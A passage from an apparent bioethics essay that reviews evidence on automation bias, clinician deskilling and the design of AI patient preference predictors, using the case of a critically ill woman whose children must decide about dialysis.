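Clinicians expect to trust AI less when patients are as ill as Mrs Hallam. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most from intensive care and emergency departments. Of these, 43 (75%) would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 25 (44%) would for critically ill ones. This caution is sensible if models perform worse for the sickest patients, but if they perform equally well, it could lead clinicians to reject good predictions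 when most is at stake.

### When doctors follow bad advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the strongest evidence of automation bias in medical experts. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

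It was reasonable for the radiologists to come to trust a system that had been right ten times in a row. Their mistake was to keep trusting it when they could see an image that contradicted its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these percentages directly to clinical practice, since the system was simulated.

A larger Swedish experiment found both benefit and harm in the same people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants then saw the photographs again in a different order, this time with diagnostic probabilities that the researchers had invented. The highest probability pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three. Overall accuracy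 rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

In Hedman and colleagues' study, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were right about the three images with incorrect AI suggestions 56% of the time without the AI and 36% with it. These doctors started from a higher level than less experienced ones, but the drop in their accuracy contradicts the paper's claim that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Participants' confidence in their answers rose slightly when the AI was right and stayed the same when it was wrong, so they may have sensed a problem with the wrong advice.

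Supporting evidence can make bad advice much harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers clinical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, with 46 dermatology specialists and trainees. Each doctor answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

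When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who found no support for CORA's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the result is a reason to worry that quoting the patient's own emails would not make a P4 safer. Ruth might find an old email persuasive even if it was about something quite different from dialysis.

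### Would they have done better by deferring?

Küper, Hedman and Chanda and their colleagues all counted how often people corrected a wrong answer after good advice and how often they kept a right answer after bad advice. We can therefore put their rates into the worked example, as if surrogates treated the 80% predictor in the same way:

| Study | Wrong answer corrected after right advice | Right answer kept after wrong advice | Correct out of 100 in the worked example |
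|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 10% | 86% | 69 |
| Hedman and colleagues | 51% | 46% | 74 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64% | 65% | 80 |

None of the three groups would do better than a surrogate who always deferred, and only Chanda and colleagues' doctors would do as well. The dermatologists in the German study would do hardly better than a surrogate with no predictor. These comparisons are rough. For example, the Swedish participants sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one even when the AI agreed with them, so some of their changes had nothing to do with its advice.

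The table does not show that doctors should always defer to AI, because in two of the studies the researchers chose or invented the advice and made it right about 80% or 86% of the time. If a model performed much worse on a hospital's own patients, the same deference would cause errors. The Swedish participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, so they had little reason to follow it every time. The dermatologists had that information but still gained almost nothing.

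### Questions with a known answer

These experiments all concern diagnosis or the management of a diagnosed condition, and the researchers had a reference answer for every case. Most research on clinicians and AI is of this kind. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis and 26 on choosing or planning treatment. Only 57 measured trust, usually by asking people how much they trusted the system, and Strong and colleagues caution that people's stated trust can differ from how much they rely on it.

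Knowing when to overrule a model makes the difference between 84 correct answers and 74. Clinicians who make diagnoses can learn this skill because biopsies and follow-up scans often show them later whether they were right to overrule the model, and which of its mistakes they tend to catch. Surrogates and intensivists rarely get such feedback, for the reasons given earlier, so they would find the skill much harder to learn.

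Deference may also be more tempting when there is no answer to check against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says people defer to an algorithm more readily when its output is difficult to verify. But Ruth and Martin care about their mother in a way that a doctor looking at photographs of eardrums does not, and they may resist a prediction that a stranger would accept. Lay people may also respond differently from clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study that tested both groups with images of skin conditions and found that AI explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

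Researchers could measure how much surrogates rely on a model by using the hypothetical cases they already use to test surrogates' accuracy. Relatives would predict a patient's answers as usual, then see the model's prediction and its probability and predict again. The results would show how often relatives correct a mistake and how often they abandon a right answer, though relatives might behave differently at a bedside.

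## What deliberation is for, and whether a confident answer ends it

Deliberation means weighing facts, values and reasons, alone or with others, before making a choice. Researchers could score the experiments on deference because every case had a right answer, but families also talk for reasons other than finding one. If Ruth and Martin discussed dialysis only to guess what their mother would choose, a sufficiently good predictor would make the discussion unnecessary. If the discussion also helps her or them in some other way, a confident prediction could deprive them of that help even when it is correct.

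### What Ruth and Martin might get from talking

The most obvious purpose of deliberation is to find the right answer. Ruth remembers the remark about the neighbour, Martin remembers the cancer treatment, and neither memory is enough on its own. *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* quotes a relative who described how the family listened to the doctor, put themselves in the father's place and wondered which option he would have chosen.

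Relatives are not especially good at predicting what matters to each other at the end of life. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, people ranked statements about what matters at the end of life, such as dying at peace with God, and predicted how a relative would rank them. The predictions correlated with the relative's own ranking at 0.42, but the correlation fell to 0.26 after the researchers adjusted for the predictors' own rankings. Much of the apparent knowledge of the other person was shared background. Ruth and Martin may therefore be drawing partly on their own values when they pool their impressions of their mother.

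People can also work out unstated values by talking. Mrs Hallam may never have formed a view about a few weeks of dialysis in a crisis, in which case her children have to ask what follows from the things she did care about. The philosopher Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the option that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour the option that fits her values. They give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drug, and argue that doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason. Ruth and Martin might disagree about whether their mother's remark expressed a settled value or a fear of hospitals, and a percentage would not resolve their disagreement.

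A family still needs reasons it can accept after the decision is made. Earp and colleagues open their 2024 article with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A court could end that dispute in a day, but the losing side would still have to understand why it lost, and the two sides may go on seeing each other for decades.

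Finally, the conversation can honour the relationship, since asking what their mother would have wanted is one of the last things Ruth and Martin can do for her. Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues, who criticise the P4, make a similar point about conversations held before a patient loses capacity, which they call an irreplaceable human process. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting such planning have achieved little. They cite a summary by Morrison and colleagues, who found no evidence that planning influences end-of-life decisions or improves families' view of the care. That is a fair reason to look for other methods as well, but it does not show that the conversations are worthless. In the hospital trial described earlier, planning left surrogates surer about what to choose.

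### A predictor that is never wrong

Clinical ethicists often ask what a patient would say if they could talk to her now. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) explains that Brudney calls this the Hypothetical Question: which treatment would the patient choose in this situation? Suppose a machine always answers this question correctly and everyone involved knows it does. If the machine predicts that Mrs Hallam would refuse dialysis, her doctors could withhold it without calling Ruth and Martin to a meeting.

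The family would lose no accuracy by accepting the machine's answer, because any conversation that changed the answer would make it less accurate. The answer would also end the dispute between S's husband and her parents, at least about what she would have chosen. If respect for Mrs Hallam's former autonomy is all that matters, she has everything she is owed once the doctors act on the machine's answer.

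But the question of what she would choose may not have a single answer. A conscious patient hears her options from a particular doctor, asks questions and sometimes changes her mind. The prostate cancer patients described earlier mostly chose the treatment in which their doctor specialised. Suppose Mrs Hallam would refuse dialysis after talking to a gloomy doctor and accept it after talking to a hopeful one. The machine could predict both choices perfectly, and somebody would still have to decide which conversation should count. Likewise, if she would refuse only because she fears needles, a prediction of refusal would be correct, but her family would have a good reason not to follow it.

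People also misjudge how they would feel in a condition they have never experienced. *Beyond prognosis* (Picon-Trevisanuto, de Lacerda-Pereira and colleagues, 2026), an essay on severe brain injury, describes the "disability paradox", in which many people with severe disabilities report better well-being than outsiders expect. Serious illness can change a person's standards and priorities, so that she comes to value a life she once thought intolerable. A perfect predictor of choices would reproduce her earlier misjudgement.

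We let conscious patients act on mistaken expectations, but a good doctor first tells them how well other people have adapted. Nobody can tell Mrs Hallam, so her children and doctors have to judge how far her old expectations should bind the woman who might wake up.

The machine's answer would at least give Ruth and Martin a strong reason they could live with, which is that their mother would have chosen this. They would not know why she would refuse, and Martin might find it hard to reconcile her refusal with the mother he remembers. Although a conversation can change the answer only if it happens before the decision, a family can still talk and make sense of the answer weeks later.

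It is less clear that skipping the conversation would wrong Mrs Hallam. If she had left a recent directive that clearly refused dialysis, few people would think her children insulted her by following it without a debate. Some patients would prefer that to an argument at their bedside. But she would have written a directive herself, and she may never have agreed to let a machine predict her wishes. Her children might then feel that strangers had decided without them. However, they might also have more time to sit with her if they no longer had to guess what she wanted.

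Some patients have no relatives or friends to speak for them, so a predictor would not displace a family conversation. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way than a predictor to estimate these patients' preferences, but they want hospitals to add safeguards because such patients are especially vulnerable.

Even with a perfect predictor, people therefore still have to decide which of the patient's possible choices counts and whether that choice should be decisive, and because real predictors are imperfect, they also have to check the answer.

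### The pull of a direct answer

A family may stop talking even when it has good reason to continue. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) see a legal danger in addition to the psychological pull of a direct, numerical answer described earlier. When substituted judgment is available, courts have given it priority over best interests, so a clinical team might feel bound by a tool that looks like the ultimate form of substituted judgment. Relatives and doctors would then find it harder to consider what they believe is best for the patient.

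Their example is Ms P, who, like Mrs Hallam, has sepsis and failing kidneys after almost a week on a ventilator. Low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have also damaged her brain. Her family does not believe dialysis would benefit her, but the algorithm's output favours it. Her relatives then have to work out whether her Facebook posts from three years ago apply to a situation nobody foresaw. They may have watched her quality of life decline since she wrote them, and they know she tended to show her friends a happy face.

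Ms P's relatives know something recent that the posts could not contain, and they would bring it out by talking. The case also fits Earp and colleagues' view that disagreement with a prediction can prompt a useful discussion. Here, the disagreement gives the family and the doctors a reason to ask whether she has changed since she wrote those posts.

No published study appears to have compared family meetings with and without a predictor, so it is unclear whether a number would end such a discussion or start one. The experiments on diagnosis give some support to each possibility. The German dermatologists mostly ignored correct advice, while the Swedish doctors and students often followed wrong advice. But both groups were judging images, with no family present to disagree with them.

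The legal danger is smaller in countries where best interests is the general test, such as England and Wales. Where substituted judgment takes priority, a hospital's lawyer might well ask the team to justify departing from a 90% prediction.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors within best-interests decisions. They argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, even if an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely inappropriately on impersonal information were correct. Such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be large. They call this use a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial setting where developers could resolve the open technical questions.

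Their proposal weakens the argument that an accurate predictor would bind everyone, because people who decide by best interests weigh the patient's likely wishes against other things. It might also appeal to some of the surrogates who rejected predictors because they had decided by best interests themselves. But it raises concerns about deliberation. Any estimate of what would be best for Mrs Hallam depends on value judgements about disability and suffering, and Ruth might not notice those judgements if she is given a percentage. Saving time may not be a benefit either, if the family would have spent that time talking.

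### Whether the clinician still has a part

Riddle (2024), in *Social Coercion, Patient Preferences, and AI-Substituted Judgments*, worries that the P4 would push clinicians out of the decision. As Earp and colleagues summarise the objection, an automated process is attractive because it avoids some human errors, such as panicking and reasoning poorly under stress. But a hospital could avoid these errors only by removing the clinicians who make them, and it would then lose abilities that only clinicians contribute.

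Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A hospital could use the P4 alongside its clinicians, which would give up some of the benefits of full automation but still gain enough to make the tool worthwhile. Rid and Wendler likewise proposed the PPP as part of shared decision-making between clinicians and surrogates.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit would remain. It could be very little, as it was for the German dermatologists.

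However, accuracy measures only part of what the intensivist adds. Even if the predictor is more accurate than she is, she can explain that the team could stop dialysis after a few days, notice that Martin has gone quiet, and recommend a course. Riddle's objection is therefore strongest against a hospital that judges its clinicians only by how often they agree with the better predictor.

### Deciding as a way of facing death

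Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, makes an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate P4. The argument, which Daus presented at a bioethics conference, draws on the philosophers Kierkegaard and Heidegger:

1. Autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people live with integrity, by identifying which of their preferences are most worth having.
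2. Facing death helps them do this. Someone who accepts that death is certain, may come at any time and will stop all her projects can better judge which projects and relationships deserve her time.
3. People face death in this way when they write an advance directive. Surrogates do it on the patient's behalf when they work out what the patient would have wanted.
4. A P4 that did this work for them would take away the occasion, and could leave both patients and surrogates with less integrity.

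Daus treats this as a drawback to weigh against better accuracy and lighter burdens. It would also undercut the claim that a P4 respects autonomy, because facing death supports people's autonomy while they are still alive.

The argument is more convincing for patients than for surrogates. A healthy woman who ticks a box to let a P4 predict her wishes skips thinking them through, which might have changed how she lives. Ballantyne and Style suggest having the P4 draft an advance directive that the person then approves or edits, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. That would preserve some of the thinking, though it is easy to approve a draft without much thought.

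Ruth and Martin, by contrast, are sitting beside a mother who will probably die this week, and they would know that with or without a prediction. Daus cites no study showing that surrogates live with more integrity after making such decisions. In Wendler and Rid's review, only a few surrogates reported benefits of any kind. Above all, the decision is about Mrs Hallam. If a predictor made her more likely to get the treatment she would have wanted, her children's personal growth would be a poor reason not to use the predictor.

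### Predictions that start a conversation

The best evidence from real patients concerns predictions meant to start deliberation. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, ran a trial in 2019 with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They wanted to increase serious illness conversations, in which clinicians, patients and families discuss the outlook, the patient's priorities and the goals of care.

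A machine-learning model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week with the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, clinicians who had not opted out received a text message reminding them to consider a conversation. Groups of clinics started the programme at different times in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had started with those that had not.

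*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023) followed the same programme for 40 weeks. The share of appointments with a recorded conversation was as follows:

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 16-week results | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk patients, 16-week results | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| All patients, 40-week results | 1.3% | 4.4% |
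| High-risk patients, 40-week results | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients, 40-week results | 0.9% | 3.0% |

Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month and hospice enrolment did not change significantly. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or distress.

Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the emails and reminders. Clinicians had already been getting weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year, so the list and the text messages were the main additions. But conversations also became about three times as common with patients whom the model had not flagged, even though clinicians received no reminders about them. Manz and colleagues suggest that this happened because clinicians had become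 used to thinking about the risk of death. The emails may also have contributed, since they counted conversations with all patients.

The form of the prediction probably matters here. The list described its patients as people "who may benefit" from a conversation, gave the dates of any earlier ones and, as Manz and colleagues describe it, showed no percentages. It gave the clinician a reason to talk without suggesting what the patient should decide. Mistakes also did little harm. Only 35% of the high-risk patients had died by the end of the 40 weeks, but a conversation about goals does little harm to someone who lives for years. A family deciding whether to withhold dialysis cannot accept anything like that rate of false alarms.

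Later trials suggest that prompts have limits. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) studied 4,450 high-risk patients. They kept the text reminders in every group and tested adding the weekly comparison with colleagues, a short questionnaire that prepared patients for the conversation, or both. Within six months, clinicians had recorded a conversation with 11.2% of patients in the group with reminders alone, 11.5% in each group with one addition and 14.1% in the group with both.

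More than 80% of the patients still had no recorded conversation, so most clinicians did not treat the model's flag as an order. Patients' reluctance seems unlikely to explain this, since 88% of those who answered the questionnaire wanted to know "all the details".

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a stronger push in 15 clinics in Tennessee. Their algorithm scored patients' need for palliative care using risk factors from a clinical guideline, rather than forecasting death. In the clinics that used it to refer patients, a nurse offered high-scoring patients a palliative care visit unless the oncologist opted out within 48 hours. Within 12 weeks, 44% of these patients had a visit, compared with 8% in the other clinics. Oncologists opted out for only 31 of 296 patients, but 99 of the remaining 265 patients did not agree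 to a visit.

Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in quality of life or in how heard and understood they felt, which was the outcome most closely related to the quality of the conversations. However, only 78 patients completed a follow-up questionnaire at 24 weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

Most developers do not test for such effects. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found that studies of models for prognosis or palliative care needs often report good accuracy but rarely show that the models changed care.

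These trials took place in cancer clinics, where patients can usually speak for themselves. Their algorithms also predicted the risk of death, and a high risk is a reason to ask a patient what she wants. A preference predictor's output is already an answer to that question, so we cannot assume it would start conversations in the same way. Mrs Hallam's prognosis is more like the flags in the trials. If the intensivist had seen a high risk of death on the second day, she could have called Ruth and Martin in before Mrs Hallam's kidneys failed, giving them four more days to talk.

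### Whether judgement fades with disuse

Even if each conversation goes well, years of relying on predictions might leave clinicians worse at judging without them. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* describes a common account of it, in which clinicians delegate a task to a machine and lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* also warns of "never-skilling", which can happen when clinicians rely on AI before they have fully developed their core skills.

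*Deskilling dilemma* defines moral deskilling as a decline in ethical sensitivity and moral judgement caused by relying too much on technology. An intensivist with this decline might not notice that a model's recommendation conflicts with her patient's values.

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help detect adenomas. They compared 795 examinations done without AI before the system was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards, when the same doctors were using it for other patients. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least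 one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That is a fall of about a fifth, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result a "signal", its label for findings that come from a single study or from a design that cannot rule out such explanations.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

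| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. For both groups, the difference between the first and last phases could be due to chance.

Both studies can be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it once the doctors no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

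However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and trainees would normally improve in that time. A trainee whose performance stayed level might have missed some learning, which would be closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

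No published study appears to have measured anything comparable for prognosis, family meetings or ethical judgement. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* comes closest to prognosis. It argues that surgeons who rely on a model to predict surgical complications might overlook what they can see during the operation, such as tension in the tissue, and that their independent judgement might weaken over time. Both effects are plausible, but the paper did not measure them.

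The colonoscopy findings are weak evidence about these other skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite Troya and colleagues, who found that doctors' eyes travelled less when AI helped them look for polyps. That could explain why doctors miss more when they search alone, but talking with a family doesn't involve a visual search.

A hospital could test for deskilling in prognosis by asking doctors for their own estimates before they see the model's, and tracking the accuracy of those estimates over several years. Withdrawing treatment would still hide some mistakes. Researchers could also record family meetings and have independent raters judge how well the doctor explored the patient's values. Ethical judgement would be the hardest to test, because no laboratory can confirm that a decision about dialysis was right in the way it can confirm an adenoma.

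Few surrogates decide for others often enough to build a skill they could lose, so the risk of losing skill is mainly to clinicians. A doctor who reads a preference predictor's output instead of asking Ruth and Martin what their mother was like gets less practice at asking. The oncologists in Pennsylvania got more practice at talking about serious illness, including with patients the model never flagged.

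## Ways of presenting a prediction that leave people to decide

The oncologists in Pennsylvania received a list of names and decided whom to talk to. In Tennessee, a nurse offered patients a palliative care visit unless the oncologist opted out. Mrs Hallam's intensivist has a similar choice about how to use the two 90% predictions. She could present the predicted refusal of dialysis as the plan, let Ruth and Martin choose whether to see it, hold it back until they have spoken, or not use it.

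The possible designs can be compared by whether they relieve the burden, leave a real choice, and keep people reasoning. These aims conflict, because part of the relief comes from having less to decide. The entries below are mostly judgements. No published study appears to have tested any of these designs on surrogates who had a model's prediction about their own relative.

| Design | Relieves the burden? | Leaves a real choice? | Keeps people reasoning? |
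|---|---|---|---|
| Soft default: the team follows the prediction unless the surrogate objects | Probably, for surrogates who are unsure | Yes, but objecting takes confidence | Only if the team asks for reasons |
| Optional use, with counselling | For those who want a prediction | Yes, unless others expect them to accept | Depends on the counselling |
| Own view first | Hardly | Yes | Yes, at least until the output appears |
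| Showing uncertainty, or withholding the output | Less than a confident answer would | Yes | Sometimes |
| Retrieving the patient's own statements | If the statements are clear | Yes | Yes |
| AI help with an advance directive | If the directive fits the situation | The patient makes the choice | Yes, but mostly beforehand |
| Time-limited trial of treatment | It postpones the hardest decision | Yes, more than once | Yes, if everyone knows what to look for |

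### A plan unless someone objects

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that Rid and Wendler imagined for the PPP. It could serve as an aid to discussion, as a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that gives way only to a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The weak default is the soft default that *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* suggests. Under it, the intensivist might say:

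> "Your mother is very ill. Of ten patients in her condition, about nine die in hospital even with dialysis. A computer tool also predicts, with 90% confidence, that she would not want dialysis. So we plan not to start it and to keep her comfortable. If you know anything that makes you think she would want it, please tell me and we will think again."

Ruth would only have to let the plan stand instead of saying "don't treat her", and that may feel less like causing her mother's death. The experiments by Botti and colleagues give this some support, since students who knew the options but left the decision to the doctors felt better than those who made it themselves.

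The weakness of the design is that Ruth may stay silent because she agrees or because she is too tired to dispute a doctor's plan and a computer's prediction. Many patients in the Tennessee trial declined the visit they were offered by default, but declining a visit is much easier than telling an intensivist that her plan is wrong.

A default also passes on the predictor's errors, so if the predictor is right 70% of the time and nobody objects, three patients in ten get the wrong course. The team can stop dialysis if someone objects later, but an objection to withholding it may come too late. A hospital could therefore use soft defaults only for courses it can reverse and ask for a spoken decision otherwise. That would be safer, but it would deny surrogates relief in the cases where they most need it.

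### An offer the family can decline

Earp and colleagues would usually give families counselling and make a P4 optional, so that families who do not want its help can carry on as before. They would also have its designers offer only well-tested questions and keep reminding users of the tool's limitations.

The anonymous reviewer who doubted that a voluntary tool would feel voluntary also called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box", fearing that once hospitals use it routinely, its influence could spread widely and be hard to measure. The worry is sensible in Ruth and Martin's case. If the intensivist tells them that a prediction exists, declining to see it may look like avoiding their mother's wishes. If Ruth wants to see it and Martin does not, he cannot really decline.

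Staff could reduce some of the pressure by asking families whether they want a prediction before running the model, so that no unseen result is already in the notes. Someone other than the treating doctor could also make the offer. Earp and colleagues propose measuring pressure in small studies, which would work best with a comparison group of families who receive no offer. Asking families who used the tool whether they felt free would miss those who were pressured without noticing.

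Making a prediction optional also raises the question of who should decide whether to use it. Nearly all the experienced surrogates said that the surrogate should decide, but earlier research cited in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that most patients prefer a method that predicts their wishes more accurately to one that causes their family less stress. Howard, Wendler and their co-authors therefore want patients and surrogates to discuss in advance how decisions should be made. A patient whose surrogate refuses to follow her chosen method could then name someone else. Mrs Hallam never had that conversation, so her children cannot know whether she would have wanted them to look at the prediction.

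### The family's view first

The intensivist could also show the predictions to everyone, but only after each person has recorded a view:

> "I have two computer predictions about your mother, and I will show you both. First, I would like each of you to write down separately what you think she would say about dialysis, why, and how sure you are. I have written down my own estimate of her chances. You can change your minds afterwards, and nobody will hold you to what you wrote."

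Ruth's note would mention the neighbour and Martin's would mention the cancer treatment, so both memories would be available to discuss before the 90% prediction appeared. A hospital could also use the notes to measure deference by counting how often people change their written view after seeing the prediction.

Experiments on other tasks give this design mixed support. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 70 American doctors to work through written diagnostic cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis from the start. Others answered first, then received the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with their own. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, although part of its improvement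 may come from looking at each case twice.

However, the doctors who saw the AI's output first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own view first, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors who held on to their first thoughts risked a lower score. Asking people for their own view first is therefore not a way to get more correct answers when the model is strong. It may still be worth doing in Mrs Hallam's situation because her children know things the model may not, and because they need reasons they can live with.

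People who write down their own answer first can still be swayed by the output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI. The AI generally improved their performance, but their second estimates moved moderately towards its figure, and more so under time pressure. The experts who felt surer of their AI-assisted answers also tended to rely on the AI more. Time pressure could have the same effect in a family meeting held between ward rounds.

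Other people may hold too firmly to their first view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Holding firm is useful if confident people are usually right, but confident surrogates are often wrong. Martin could write "very sure", feel bound by it in front of his sister, and then find it more painful when the prediction contradicts him than if he had written nothing.

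Staff should also keep the written views from the model. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis did not stay independent of them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' input can push an AI towards good or bad advice. In one of its workflows, the AI finishes its analysis before the clinician shares any reasoning. If staff gave Martin's note to a P4 and it then predicted that his mother would accept dialysis, he might mistake his own opinion for independent support.

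People can make a decision about resuscitation before they see a prediction, at least when they are deciding for themselves. In workshops run by Sim and colleagues, participants committed to a choice in each of five scenarios before seeing their AI agent's recommendation, according to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*. The 86.7% agreement between participants and the agent therefore cannot come from people changing their choices to match the recommendations, though their corrections to the agent between scenarios may have raised the figure.

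### Frequencies, words and blanks

Another approach is to make the output less commanding. *Handlungsempfehlung zeitlich begrenzter Therapieversuch in der Neurointensivmedizin* (Alonso, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), a set of German recommendations on severe brain injury, advises doctors not to tell a family that the patient has a 50% chance of severe disability. It prefers "of ten patients in the same situation, five will remain severely disabled", because a probability describes a group and not an individual. It also suggests describing the best, worst and most likely cases. For Mrs Hallam, the best case might be going home after some weeks with working kidneys, the worst might be weeks on machines before she dies, and the most likely is death in hospital even with dialysis.

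They advise doctors not to say "we can do nothing more for him", because the family may feel that the team has given up on the patient. They suggest naming what the team can still do, such as preventing pain. But in Botti and colleagues' third experiment, a statement similar to the rejected one removed the extra distress of choosing. The German wording is kinder and more accurate, but it may leave more of the decision, and so more of that distress, with the family.

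Frequencies also don't show how much the estimate might change if someone rebuilt the model. The intensivist would have to explain that separately, and families who already interpret grim forecasts too optimistically might take it as further reason for hope.

In experiments on other tasks, showing probabilities has not reliably improved decisions. Cohen and colleagues ran two more studies with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw its probabilities for every option got 60.5% right, which was not significantly more than people who saw only its answer. On questions from the American law school admission test, people got 47.0% right with probabilities, 48.5% with only the answer and 72.5% with an explanation written by the AI. Explanations probably helped on the law school questions and not on the visual puzzles because a reader can check a logical argument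 line by line, which is harder to do with an explanation of why Mrs Hallam would refuse dialysis.

Similarly, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which richer displays changed how often people followed an AI's advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those.

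If people cannot spot bad predictions, a system could hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, nearly all hospital doctors or other staff who treat acute breathing failure. The clinicians read real cases and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which could be present or absent. They did three cases alone and six with an AI. The AI showed one group every prediction. For the other group, it withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

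Clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time on the conditions that the AI got wrong, but only 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians, especially those who had not used AI in their practice before, then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Many apparently took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be either answer.

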